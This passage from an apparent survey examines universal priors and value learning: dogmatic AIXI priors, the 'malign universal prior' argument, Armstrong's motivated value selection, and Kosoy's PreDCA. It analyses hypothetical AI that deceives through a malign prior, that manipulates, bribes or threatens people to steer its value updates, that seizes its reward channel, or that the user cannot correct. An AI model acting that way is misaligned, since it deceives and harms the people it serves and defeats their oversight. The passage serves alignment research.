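This mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is a universal prior. While the agent does nothing, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so the evidence never changes their relative weights, and ν keeps its probability of 1/(1 + ε). If average reward runs from 0 to 1, departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure that doing anything leads to permanent disaster. It does nothing as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 from doing nothing, even if another policy would earn 1 at every step. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

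The dogma survives because the agent never tries the actions that would refute it. A passive observer doesn't choose its evidence, so Solomonoff's error bound holds for it under any universal prior. Even a dogmatic AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter's theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that an observer will learn to predict a person's behaviour.

But an observer who acts on the inferred values becomes an agent, and its own prior can be dogmatic. For example, the observer might be almost certain that the person would hate any change to their routine, and so never offer them one. Making an agent explore more than its prior recommends would help, but Leike and Hutter warn that this can require actions the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The observer also needs the person's reactions to reveal their values, or it won't learn about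 them by exploring.

The observed agent may have a dogmatic prior too. Leike and Hutter show that for any policy and any finite lifetime, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one. Someone who never leaves home might love cafés but be convinced that going out would end in disaster. An observer that models people as versions of AIXI therefore has to make assumptions about their reference machines as well as choose its own.

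### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind these priors as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, which gave each universal machine a probability of simulating each other machine, with higher probabilities for shorter interpreters. Each machine's weight would be the long-run share of time spent on it by a process that jumps between machines with these probabilities, so nobody would have to choose a starting point. The attempt failed because no stable set of shares exists.

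Another option is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some standard machine. But someone has to choose the standard machine, and the rule may not exclude the bad priors. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind a dogmatic prior can run an ordinary machine's programs with only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, but it may still be short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* leaves open whether the need to choose a machine makes complexity subjective.

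### Programs that contain other agents

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign" because some of the programs in it contain agents with goals of their own. Xu uses an invented version of Python to show how the shortest program for a task can be an indirect one. In this version, the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in the invented language is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times and put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs what a camera sees might work by simulating a different universe.

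Xu gives a full account of the argument, and Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct it in order to rebut it. Its steps are:

1. The universal prior penalises programs for their length but not for their running time, so a program that simulates a universe for billions of years can have a large weight.
2. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves.
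3. Some civilisations in these universes realise that a short program describes their universe, and that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions.
4. Some of them want to influence those decisions.
5. They can control the events that the program copies to its output.
6. They use these events to broadcast the data that such a decision-maker would see, so their program fits the evidence.
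7. Their program is short enough to have a large share of the posterior.
8. At a decisive moment, they broadcast something that serves their own goals instead.

The first two steps are plausible. Xu estimates that a universe with intelligent life could take about 16 bytes to specify, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 16 bytes include 8 for the starting pattern of a Game of Life and about 2 for a rule for which cell to read and when.

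A civilisation's motive for trying this is more doubtful, because the attempt would take a lot of computing, the civilisation would never learn whether it had succeeded, and rival civilisations might cancel one another out. Xu replies that the simplest universe might have most of the influence, and that equally simple universes could take turns by each acting with a small probability. Christiano notes that a civilisation that tries this with a probability of 1% loses only about 7 bits.

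The civilisation also has to know where its program's output comes from. In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), Cohen points out that nothing inside a simulated universe depends on the output, so its inhabitants can't observe which events determine it. The discussion of that response describes a simulated machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even inhabitants who understood the rest of their physics would face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

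Christiano answers that a civilisation trying to be read can ignore the output rules it has no chance of controlling and target many of the others at once. A program that simulates our universe and reads a particular camera also needs a very specific output rule. Christiano thinks such a civilisation should match far more of the possible rules than a camera that happens to be somewhere on Earth. This is a good reply to the claim that control is impossible, but it doesn't show that the attempt would be worth the effort.

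### Which program is shorter?

The argument depends most on the seventh step. A direct program that simulates our universe and reads the camera has to specify our universe and the camera's place in it. The civilisation has to pick out the same universe and camera from all its possible targets, so, as Cohen and Hutter point out, this difficulty applies to both programs. The civilisation's program also has to specify the civilisation's own universe, which Xu estimates takes 128 bits.

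The civilisation can make up some of this difference by choosing its targets. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits the civilisation, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Targeting only these saves 30 to 40 bits. On these figures alone, the civilisation's program is still at least 88 bits longer than the direct one. Only the difference in length affects the two programs' relative probability, and 88 bits makes the longer one 2^88 times less probable, although Xu considers 16 bytes negligible beside the million bytes or more of information in the decision-maker's data.

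A larger saving might come from the camera's location. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, notes that under the universal prior, observations could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The direct program needs bits to point to an inhabited planet, whereas a civilisation that cares only about decision-makers can omit most of those bits. If one place in 2^200 belonged to a decision-maker, the saving would be 200 bits.

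Cohen and Hutter reply that a program can make the same saving without a civilisation, by sampling directly from whatever distribution of important and exploitable worlds the civilisation would use. This should be simpler than describing beings who evolve, decide to influence other universes and then sample from that distribution. Christiano had anticipated this objection, and argued that defining "someone making an important decision with this very prior" inside the prior may take more bits than describing a simple universe whose inhabitants work it out for themselves.

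Nobody has calculated these lengths. Wyeth considers it unclear which side needs more bits, but expects the direct program's extra length to be at most slightly greater than that of the civilisation's physics, because those physics already produce intelligence. The two programs would then be similar in length, and a civilisation with only a small share of the posterior would have little influence.

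### How much harm could it do?

Xu points out that a program doesn't need extra code to switch from true to false broadcasts, because its inhabitants come up with the plan to switch.

Solomonoff's error bound limits how often the prior can mislead. If the direct program takes 1,000 bits, the observer can give the true next symbol a probability below 1/2 at most 1,386 times. But a civilisation would choose carefully when to mislead the observer, and one wrong prediction about an irreversible decision might be enough to achieve its aim. The bound also assumes that a program could generate the data. That assumption may fail if the observer's predictions affect what happens, because no program can calculate the universal prior.

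The civilisation can't calculate the prior either. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) argues that the civilisation could control the prior only if understanding it well enough to do so took much less computing power than using it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, because some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others. That is true of ordinary algorithms, but it doesn't establish that anyone could predict the universal prior well enough to exploit it.

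Some of the later debate is about whether the problem is specific to the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning programs. The argument is that if civilisations simulate pivotal moments millions of times, anyone who seems to be living through one is probably in a simulation. On this view, an observer who takes that possibility seriously is reasoning well.

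Wyeth used to hold a similar view, but now thinks the universal prior gives the possibility too much weight. People know that anyone who reasons about the universe is part of it, so they aren't surprised to find themselves on an inhabited planet. Solomonoff's method doesn't include the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, which makes receiving data from a sensor on such a planet a remarkable coincidence that a civilisation interested in decision-makers would explain. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. Few moments have short descriptions, so an observer who keeps passing important moments without interference should gradually stop expecting it.

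### Reading a policy from another universe

Kokotajlo applies the argument to value inference. If a civilisation in a simple universe simulated ours and wrote out one person's policy in flaming letters, the shortest program for that policy might be one that runs the simple universe until the letters appear and then reads them.

This would refute the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis for that person. In the earlier example, the sensible pair was the shortest way to generate the policy, at 1,000 bits. If the flaming letters provide the policy in 950 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 960 bits. The sensible pair then becomes about a trillion times less probable than any of them.

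This can happen without anyone broadcasting anything false. The program gives the right action in every situation, so Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors offers no protection. A civilisation that did want to interfere could also write out a reward function of its choice, since for any reward function, some planner produces the same policy.

Kokotajlo's scenario requires a civilisation to take a detailed interest in one person, including what they would do in situations that never come up. A more ordinary program could have the same effect by simulating our own universe, finding the person, putting a copy of them in each situation and recording what the copy does. This program contains laws of physics and a location, but no separate reward function or planner. If it is shorter than any psychological description of the person, the sensible pair of planner and reward function isn't the simplest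 way to generate the policy. It might not be shorter, because it would also have to specify any chance events that made the person who they are.

One participant in the debate describes a further danger, where an observer that learns about people through a camera might come to believe that it is in a simulation and that the person on the screen is a puppet with the simulators' values. The observer could then predict the person's behaviour correctly and still serve the simulators. Kosoy's proposal for an AI that learns its user's values includes a filter meant to exclude such hypotheses.

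### Charging for computing time

How much a speed prior helps depends on how heavily it penalizes running time. The measure Kt from the earlier section adds only the logarithm of the running time to a program's length. Suppose that simulating our universe up to the present takes 2^400 steps, and that simulating another universe with ours inside it takes 1,000 times as many. Kt then adds 400 bits to the direct program and about 410 to the indirect one. That 10-bit difference might not be enough to determine which program gets more weight.

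Kt gives a much larger advantage to programs that avoid simulating a universe. A psychological model of the person that runs in 2^50 steps would gain 350 bits relative to the direct simulation. This makes the best explanation more likely to describe the person in terms of goals and plans.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a stricter measure, KT, which adds the number of steps itself. This would effectively rule out a program that runs for 2^400 steps. A commenter on Wyeth's post instead suggests giving equal weight to all programs below a fixed length and running time. The commenter says this keeps a version of Solomonoff's error bound that compares the observer with the best predictor within those limits. Another participant points out that such limits would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The first commenter accepts this because scientists also mostly work with approximations.

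The two participants disagree about whether this would make the predictions safe. The second worries that the best program within the limits might be an efficient learning algorithm with its own goals, which could predict accurately until a false prediction served those goals. The first doubts that a general learner would be the shortest program, and thinks the error bound is enough protection. However, the bound limits the total error but not how much harm a single error can do.

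Penalising programs for their running time doesn't remove the prior's dependence on the reference machine. If two goals predict the same behaviour and their programs run equally fast, the odds between them still depend on how long each program is in the reference machine's language.

It doesn't eliminate the degenerate pairs either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in their Appendix A that the complexity of these pairs stays close to the minimum under KT as well as Kt. The indifferent pair can be built from the least complex way of producing the person's behaviour, whatever that is. Even if the sensible pair is the least complex way, its complexity is only a few bits lower than the indifferent pair's.

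KT penalises the greedy pair more than Kt does. If the policy takes a million steps to choose between two actions, running it a second time to check the other action adds about a million bits under KT but only 1 bit under Kt. Under KT, the greedy pair therefore remains competitive only if the planner can avoid the second run by reading the reward function's code.

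## Agents that adopt the values they infer

An observer that acts on someone's behalf usually has to start before it knows what they want, and some of its uncertainty may never go away. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, describes an agent like AIXI that acts under this uncertainty. It has a pool of possible utility functions and scores each action *a* by

the sum over all histories h of P₁(h | past, a) × [the sum over all U of P₂(U | h) × U(h)]

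A history h covers everything the agent does and observes over its lifetime. P₁ is the agent's forecast of what it will do and observe after the action, which can come from the universal prior. P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given all of h. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

In an example from the post *value learners and wireheading*, a drone is bringing someone a sandwich and can fly to their workplace or their home. Suppose each is equally likely to be the right place, a correct delivery is worth 1, and checking the person's calendar first reduces the value by 0.1. Flying off without checking is worth 0.5. Checking first is worth 0.9, because in every history that includes the check, the drone delivers to the place that is then more likely to be right under P₂.

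Dewey's formula needs P₂ but doesn't supply it. By Bayes' rule,

P₂(U | h) ∝ P(U) × P(the person's behaviour in h | U and the rest of h)

As in universal IRL, the universal prior can supply the first factor, P₁, but someone has to supply the second, P₂. The agent can correct P₁ by comparing its forecasts with what happens, but it can't correct P₂ this way because P₂ determines what any event implies about values.

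The bracket in the formula is a function of h, so Dewey's agent maximises a single fixed utility function that includes P₂. If P₂ is based on whatever the person last says they want, a history in which the agent persuades them to want something easy to achieve counts as a success.

### AIXI without rewards

Hutter's original AIXI can't maximise such a function, because it maximises rewards that arrive with its observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions that score whole histories. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal prior, and its observations need not include a reward.

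A best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that any two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Wyeth and Hutter give an example where the utility function is not continuous. An agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. Pressing one step later always earns more, so no policy is best. A value learner could likewise keep asking questions and never help, if each further question slightly improved its estimate and delay did not reduce its utility.

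The extension also has to deal with programs that stop producing output. No algorithm can remove them all from the universal prior, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The missing probability could be read as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of death.

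The interpretation of the missing probability can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 1. A risky action earns 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2^(−t). If the missing probability means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst continuation, always taking the risk is worth 4/3, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2 and so even the worst continuation earns 1 per step. The designer of a value learner therefore has to decide how good a person's life is in a history that a hypothesis describes only up to some point.

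### Avoiding the answer

An agent that learns values while acting on them may try to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It gives each a probability of one half and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also first ask which it should do, and it will believe the answer.

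Suppose the agent mistakenly judges its future actions by its present probabilities. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. Dewey's formula avoids this mistake by judging each history by the probabilities the agent would have after that history. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

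But suppose the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", while its probabilities stay at one half until it hears the answer. Asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question and kills three people. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would make an effort to get someone to confirm that cake is right. Armstrong suggests that a capable agent could ask leading questions, choose moments when people are tired, bribe or threaten them, or take over the channel and answer the question itself.

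To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action change the expected probability of any utility function:

the expected value of P(U) after action a = P(U) now

Even an agent that meets this condition can prefer not to learn which values are right. Suppose it doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, but will find out before it acts. It can then make three of whichever is easier or one of the other. If it expects to hear that the harder one is right, its probabilities for cake and death remain equal on average, so the condition holds. But listening lowers its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not listen. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition by requiring it to hold given any fact as well.

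Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, and suspects the condition may be too strict. An agent meets the basic condition automatically if it treats a person's values as a fact that its own actions can't change and updates by Bayes' rule, because it already believes any answer it can predict. It still needs a model of the person that discounts answers given under pressure.

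Armstrong also describes an agent that doesn't care whether its values change. When it receives a signal to switch from utility function u to v, it adds a constant to its new utility function:

v − (expected v after switching) + (expected u if the switch had failed)

Suppose an agent that may switch from maximising u to maximising v expects 1.5 from u and 1 from v. It adds 0.5 to what it expects from v, so it expects 1.5 either way and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. Armstrong proves that the agent maximises u alone before the switch and v alone afterwards.

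Because of this indifference, a machine that currently thinks someone cares only about the café might sell their home for a tiny gain, even if it knows that tomorrow it will learn how much they love that home. Armstrong also mentions that such an agent may not look after the mechanism that updates its values, and could build other agents without one.

### Rewards used only for teaching

In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) worry that an agent rewarded for making people happy might force them to smile or seize the reward channel. They find Dewey's framework too general to show how to prevent this. In their modified AIXI, rewards only start the process of learning values. The agent uses the rewards to infer which states of the world are good, then pursues those states even after the rewards stop.

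Potapov and Rodionov tested this on simple learning agents in three kinds of simulated environment. One action was dangerous, and during a teaching period the agents received a "social" reward of −100 for taking it. The social rewards then stopped, and all the other rewards were changed at random. Ordinary learners reached the bad state in 30%, 78% and 60% of cases in the three environments. Agents that had stored the values they learned did so in 2%, 9% and 2%, about as rarely as agents that still received the social rewards. But the danger stayed in the same place throughout, so the agents never had to recognise it in a new situation.

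To learn directly from other agents, the modified AIXI uses world models with a particular structure:

(a program for the surroundings; for each other agent, a program and its supposed history of actions and observations)

Potapov and Rodionov call the preference for such models an "ethical bias". This bias makes worlds that contain agents shorter to describe. If there are no other agents, the model is the same as the original AIXI's. To simplify the theory, they suggest assuming that the other agents are versions of AIXI with values worth adopting.

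In simulations with two agents, a model that included the second agent was at first longer than one that left it out, because it had to describe that agent's rewards and how it learns. After enough steps, it predicted events so much better that its total description became shorter. This shows that an observer could detect the second agent. But Potapov and Rodionov didn't compare models that gave the second agent different values, so the test doesn't show that the shortest model would give that agent the right values.

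They tried a more direct way to learn those values. The first agent repeats one action in a given state for a while, counts how often the world returns to that state, and then does the same with another action. If the second agent can influence which states occur, it should bring the world back more often to states in which the first agent does something the second agent likes. In their simulations, the second agent earned almost as much reward as it did when the first agent could see its rewards directly.

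The method assumes that agents go where they are better off. This assumption would fail for Alice, who gives in to doughnuts on her way to the vegetarian café. A helper that put doughnuts on her route and counted her visits would conclude that she wanted them there.

Potapov and Rodionov leave open how to recognise different kinds of agent, what should count as an agent, and how to combine the values of several agents. They also ask whether a short program could describe the universe as an agent. If so, their empathic machine would adopt the universe's values, and they don't know whether that would be safe.

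### PreDCA

Kosoy's protocol PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, tries to identify the right agent by its role in the AI's own history. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop, in which a hypothesis describes the whole universe from the outside, with the AI as one part of it. The AI would proceed as follows:

1. It finds out which programs the universe runs, by asking whether the universe would look different if a program had a different output. If a café's till runs a certain program, for example, a different output would change the receipts.
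2. It works out which of these programs are agents and what their utility functions are, using Kosoy's rule that favours simple goals that are hard to achieve.
3. It looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from ever existing.
4. It discards every hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation run by a civilisation of the kind in the malign-prior argument.
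5. It identifies the user as the precursor most closely connected to it. To measure this, it imagines taking random actions and calculates how soon, and how fully, each agent's observations would reflect them.
6. It combines the utility functions that the user has under the remaining hypotheses and pursues the result. Alternatively, the hypotheses could vote on what to do, with votes in proportion to their prior probabilities.

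The AI uses only the utility function that the user had before the AI existed, so it gains nothing by changing the user later. It also has no reward channel to seize. However, it won't follow a later change in the user's tastes unless the earlier utility function already favoured doing so. It must also reconstruct the user's past from evidence that still exists. One reader asked what would happen if someone destroyed or faked that evidence. Another participant answered that a capable AI would find enough traces, but the reader doubted this.

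Kosoy lists three main weaknesses. First, the definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. For instance, if a hypothesis states with certainty that a programmer built the AI, supposing that the programmer did otherwise contradicts the hypothesis, and the test fails to detect the programmer. Kosoy suggests also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether the programmer built the AI. Second, Kosoy has no concrete plan for the classifier in step 4, which would need knowledge from outside computer science. Third, once the AI is confident that it has found the right utility function, it will defer to the user only as far as that function requires. If the inference is wrong, the user may have no way to correct it. Kosoy hopes that tools for examining the AI's reasoning would reduce this danger.

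Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, argues that step 1 can find programs that aren't running. Suppose one program searches for a proof that a mathematical theory is consistent, another searches for a contradiction in it, and exactly one of them can succeed. Because their outputs depend on each other, the universe would look different if the second program had a different output, even if the universe runs only the first. The test therefore counts both as running. Kosoy replies that this won't make the AI see people who don't exist, because a real or simulated person involves many other computations, and the universe would have to contain information about those too.

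Soto also objects that the framework can give only positive value to running a program, so the AI will always want more programs to run. That makes it hard to represent someone's wish that a simulation of suffering not run.

Soto also worries that the protocol would lock in the quirks of people's present behaviour along with their values. Kosoy doesn't consider this lock-in a meaningful concern, because people's current preferences can include leaving future generations free to decide. This answer works only if the AI has already separated the preferences from the quirks.

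Soto and Kosoy still disagree about whether anyone can keep hostile hypotheses out of such a vast search. Soto doubts that approximate filters would be enough. Kosoy points to cryptography, where some protocols resist every attack under stated assumptions, and hopes to prove something similar. The idea is that an AI and a user who start from similar priors and observe each other closely should come to agree about the world. The AI could then accept a false hypothesis about who its user is only if the user believed it too. Nobody has proved this, and Kosoy notes that the theorem might require the AI and the user to have similar utility functions, which is what the protocol is supposed to achieve. The plan also assumes a learning algorithm that reliably finds the correct hypothesis.

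### Where the person ends

All these designs need a boundary between the observed agent and its surroundings, and where that boundary lies can change the inferred values. Suppose the forgetful café-lover relies on an alarm clock and leaves home on only half the days when it fails. If the clock is part of the surroundings, those days show how the person chooses without it, and an observer using the exponential rule will infer a fondness for home. If the clock is part of the person, its failure is a breakdown, like an illness, and shows little about what they want.

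Potapov and Rodionov's model requires a guess about what each agent has observed and done, which they admit is practically impossible to get exactly right. PreDCA looks for programs rather than bodies, but it still needs a boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Kosoy notes that specifying an agent may also require specifying which outside computations count as part of its thinking. The same question arises over whether a notebook counts as part of the thinking of a person who plans with it.

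In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) puts everything the agent and the world produce into a single stream of symbols. A separate rule, called a gate, determines who writes next. Without a record of the gate, the symbols may not show where an action ends and an observation begins. Designers can build a gate into their own machine, but someone observing a person has to infer it.

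### One's own actions are not evidence

The boundary also determines which events an agent may learn from. In Ortega's theory, each hypothesis p is a program that generates both actions and observations. When the agent updates its beliefs, it leaves out the probabilities of its own actions:

weight of p ∝ prior weight of p × the product over all steps of P_p(observation | earlier history, own action)

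Suppose a machine has to serve someone a drink and gives two hypotheses equal weight. Under one, the person likes coffee and the server brings coffee 90% of the time. Under the other, the person likes tea and the server brings coffee 10% of the time. The machine serves coffee three times, and the person doesn't react. If the machine counted its own choices as evidence, it would assign a 99.9% probability to the person liking coffee, although it has learned nothing about the person. Under Ortega's rule, the probability stays at 50%.

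The person's response does count as evidence. If coffee-lovers smile at a cup of coffee 80% of the time and tea-lovers 20% of the time, one smile raises the probability that the person loves coffee from 50% to 80%. Other people's choices also count. If the machine sees the person's regular waiter bring coffee once, the probability rises from 50% to 90%, because the waiter may know something the machine doesn't.

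Ortega uses this rule to build an agent that learns by imitation, without needing to infer a reward function. At each step the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and acts as that hypothesis prescribes. The agent's target is the action the world would have produced in its place, which it observes at some steps and must produce itself at others. If a program can generate the target, the agent's total divergence from it is finite, so the agent departs widely from it only a finite number of times.

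This is close to Solomonoff's guarantee for prediction, but a perfect imitator copies a person's mistakes too. Ortega shows that the agent can also learn to maximise rewards if it is taught that pattern, but someone then has to supply the rewards.

A value learner needs the same distinction in P₂. If a machine drives someone to the café every morning, finding them there is almost no evidence of whether they like it. Their behaviour on a morning when they could take the car anywhere is much stronger evidence.

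### Universal agents that model one another

Inference is more complicated when the other agent is also predicting the machine. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains another AIXI. Potapov and Rodionov set this difficulty aside. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations.

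The agent's predictions are sure to converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. To meet this condition, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Two agents that share such an oracle can predict each other consistently, without an endless regress of "I think that you think that I think". This removes one obstacle to value inference between universal agents, since each can include the other in its model of the world. But they still need a way to divide each other's policies into values and planning.

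The theory also conflicts with Ortega's rule, because these agents treat their own actions as evidence. Suppose two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as a pure intervention defects, while one that treats its choice as evidence cooperates because it expects its copy to choose the same.

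Meulemans and colleagues show that a universal prior encourages this kind of reasoning even between agents that aren't exact copies. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same program can describe both. An agent using the prior therefore expects other agents to resemble itself.

A value learner that reasoned in this way could take its own decision to serve coffee as a sign that the person likes coffee. That would be sensible if the learner and the person were alike, but it would break Armstrong's condition that no action should change the expected probability of a utility function. If coffee were easier to make than tea, the learner would have a reason to serve coffee just to become more confident that the person wanted it.

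## Evidence and assumptions beyond behaviour

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, the observer knows only the person's policy. Real observers also hear people say what they want and regret, can study how humans evolved, and may one day be able to examine a brain in full detail. One reader of the Occam's razor debate therefore objected that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem. The reader argued that an explanation of someone's values has to fit all the evidence, and that a remark like "my reward function is not empty" seems to rule out the degenerate pairs.

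The reader accepted that the theorem would apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds. But an observer who met an alien from our own universe could use what it knew about evolution and what the alien said. Physicists have no similar help in telling which part of a theory is law and which is initial conditions. Kokotajlo, who had drawn the parallel with physics, agreed that this was an important difference.

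Armstrong replied that a statement is a speech act, and therefore another piece of behaviour. The observer still has to decide whether the statement is true and what its words refer to.

### A person on the sofa

Suppose that someone watches television every evening and says "I should be exercising" while doing so.

| Explanation | What they value | Why they watch television | Why they say it |
|---|---|---|---|
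| Weak will | Fitness above television | They give in to temptation | They mean it |
| Good manners | Television above fitness | They prefer it | They want to seem conscientious |
| Greedy pair | Doing and saying exactly this | They want to | They want to |

All three explanations predict the same picture and the same sound, so the remark rules out none of them if "fitting the evidence" means predicting it. If it means making the remark true, only the first explanation fits, but then the observer has assumed that the person is sincere. The objection works only in the second sense, so anyone who raises it must accept Armstrong's point.

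The observer may only have to assume how reliable such statements are, as in Taylor's example about heroin. But someone would need a group of people whose real preferences they already knew to measure that reliability.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't remove the difficulty. If the person pays for a device that locks the television at eight o'clock, most of us would conclude that they want to exercise. But the greedy pair still fits if the purchase is added to the list of things the person wants. The list need not get long because, as in the Occam exchange, it can be defined using the shortest program for the behaviour, whatever that behaviour is.

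Using evolution as evidence also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea that many biases made good use of a limited brain in our ancestors' environment, which could tell an observer what kind of planner to expect. They think this inference would be extremely hard in practice. It also assumes that people roughly aim at reproductive fitness, which they don't. A liking for rest may once have saved scarce energy, but that doesn't tell us whether it is a value or a bias today.

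Armstrong and Mindermann object to the observer simply accepting the person's own view of where they go wrong, because that view is unstable. They cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions in a survey can also change what people say they value.

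Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences*, suggests using the conflict between words and deeds as evidence. If the same preferences and beliefs underlie what a person does and what they approve of, any difference between the two must come from bias. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. Using this evidence could reduce the assumptions an observer needs, but it doesn't show whether the actions or the approval are biased. Someone who sits on the sofa watching television despite disapproving of it may act from weakness, or may disapprove only because other people do.

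### What a normative assumption is

Armstrong and Mindermann define a normative assumption as an assumption about the reward function, the planner or both that cannot be deduced from observations, and that lets an observer focus on good ways of dividing a policy into a planner and a reward function. Such an assumption changes the relative probabilities of planner-reward pairs that predict exactly the same observations.

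The need for one is visible in the likelihood of a policy π given a reward function R:

P(π | R) = the sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The first factor is easy to compute, since a deterministic planner either turns R into π or doesn't. The second, P(p), is the probability that the person uses planner p, and the likelihood is undefined without it.

Suppose there are only two planners. Strong-willed people do whatever they value most, and weak-willed people watch television whatever they value. If the observer thinks that 30% of people are weak-willed, television-watching has a likelihood of 0.3 for someone who values fitness more and 1 for someone who values television more. Starting from even odds, the probability that a person seen watching television values fitness more falls to 0.3 / 1.3, or 23%. If the observer thinks that 90% are weak-willed, it falls only to 47%. The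 observer cannot work out which figure to use by seeing the person watch television on more evenings.

The exponential rule is a very strong normative assumption because it gives all the weight to one kind of planner. Models of named biases spread the weight over a few more kinds. Armstrong's examples are still weaker assumptions, such as "people are at least weakly rational" and "people often don't think of courses of action they have never seen". Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be. The comparison fits best when the observer intends to act on the answer, because calling weak will a mistake is then a decision about what to help the person do.

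### Alice's two programs

Evidence about an agent's internal processes may help to infer its values. Armstrong and Mindermann develop this idea in Appendix C of their paper, using the poker game between Alice and Bob, in which Alice may want either Bob's money or his affection. She has a full house of three kings and two tens. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could be holding, only the other two tens would beat her.

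Alice matches Bob's bet, and either of two short programs would make her do so. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards, which gives 989/990, and matches the bet if the chance is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's confident manner, which gives a low number, and matches the bet if the chance is *below* one half. If she had weak cards against a confident Bob, the first program would make her fold and the second would make her match the bet. A reader of the first program would conclude that she wants to win, while a reader of the second would conclude that she wants to lose.

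This works because the programs contain labels such as "cards" and "chance of winning", which a brain lacks. An observer of a brain would find some quantity x, and a rule that Alice matches the bet when x is above one half, and would have to work out what x stands for. This is the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols inside a system get their meaning. Armstrong's approach is to test which facts in the world x predicts. If x changes when Alice's cards change but not when Bob starts to sweat, it is probably an estimate based on the cards.

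Even perfect labels on an agent's program don't determine what the agent wants. A competent player who wants money would follow the rule "match the bet if you will probably win", but so would a hopelessly confused player who wants to lose. We reject the second interpretation because we assume that people aren't systematically wrong about how to get what they want, and that assumption isn't in the program.

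### Opening the box

Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of someone's brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a function that takes in the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong's program with two buttons and a switch, described earlier, supports that guess, because a reader can know every line of its code and still not know its preferences.

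Such a function may be hard to find because the brain doesn't keep beliefs, preferences and biases apart. Armstrong says that anchoring on an irrelevant number is formally very close to a taste. Hindsight bias looks quite different from both. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity draw on the machinery of disgust. If an observer searched a person's policy for simple underlying variables, Armstrong would expect each one to be a mixture of belief, preference and bias.

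In the optimistic scenario described earlier, a few labelled examples let the observer learn from everything people have written about themselves, from psychology papers to novels. Once it roughly understands what a preference is, it can read a paper on preferences and learn more. In the pessimistic scenario, the observer treats the paper only as another piece of human behaviour, every word of which it could have predicted.

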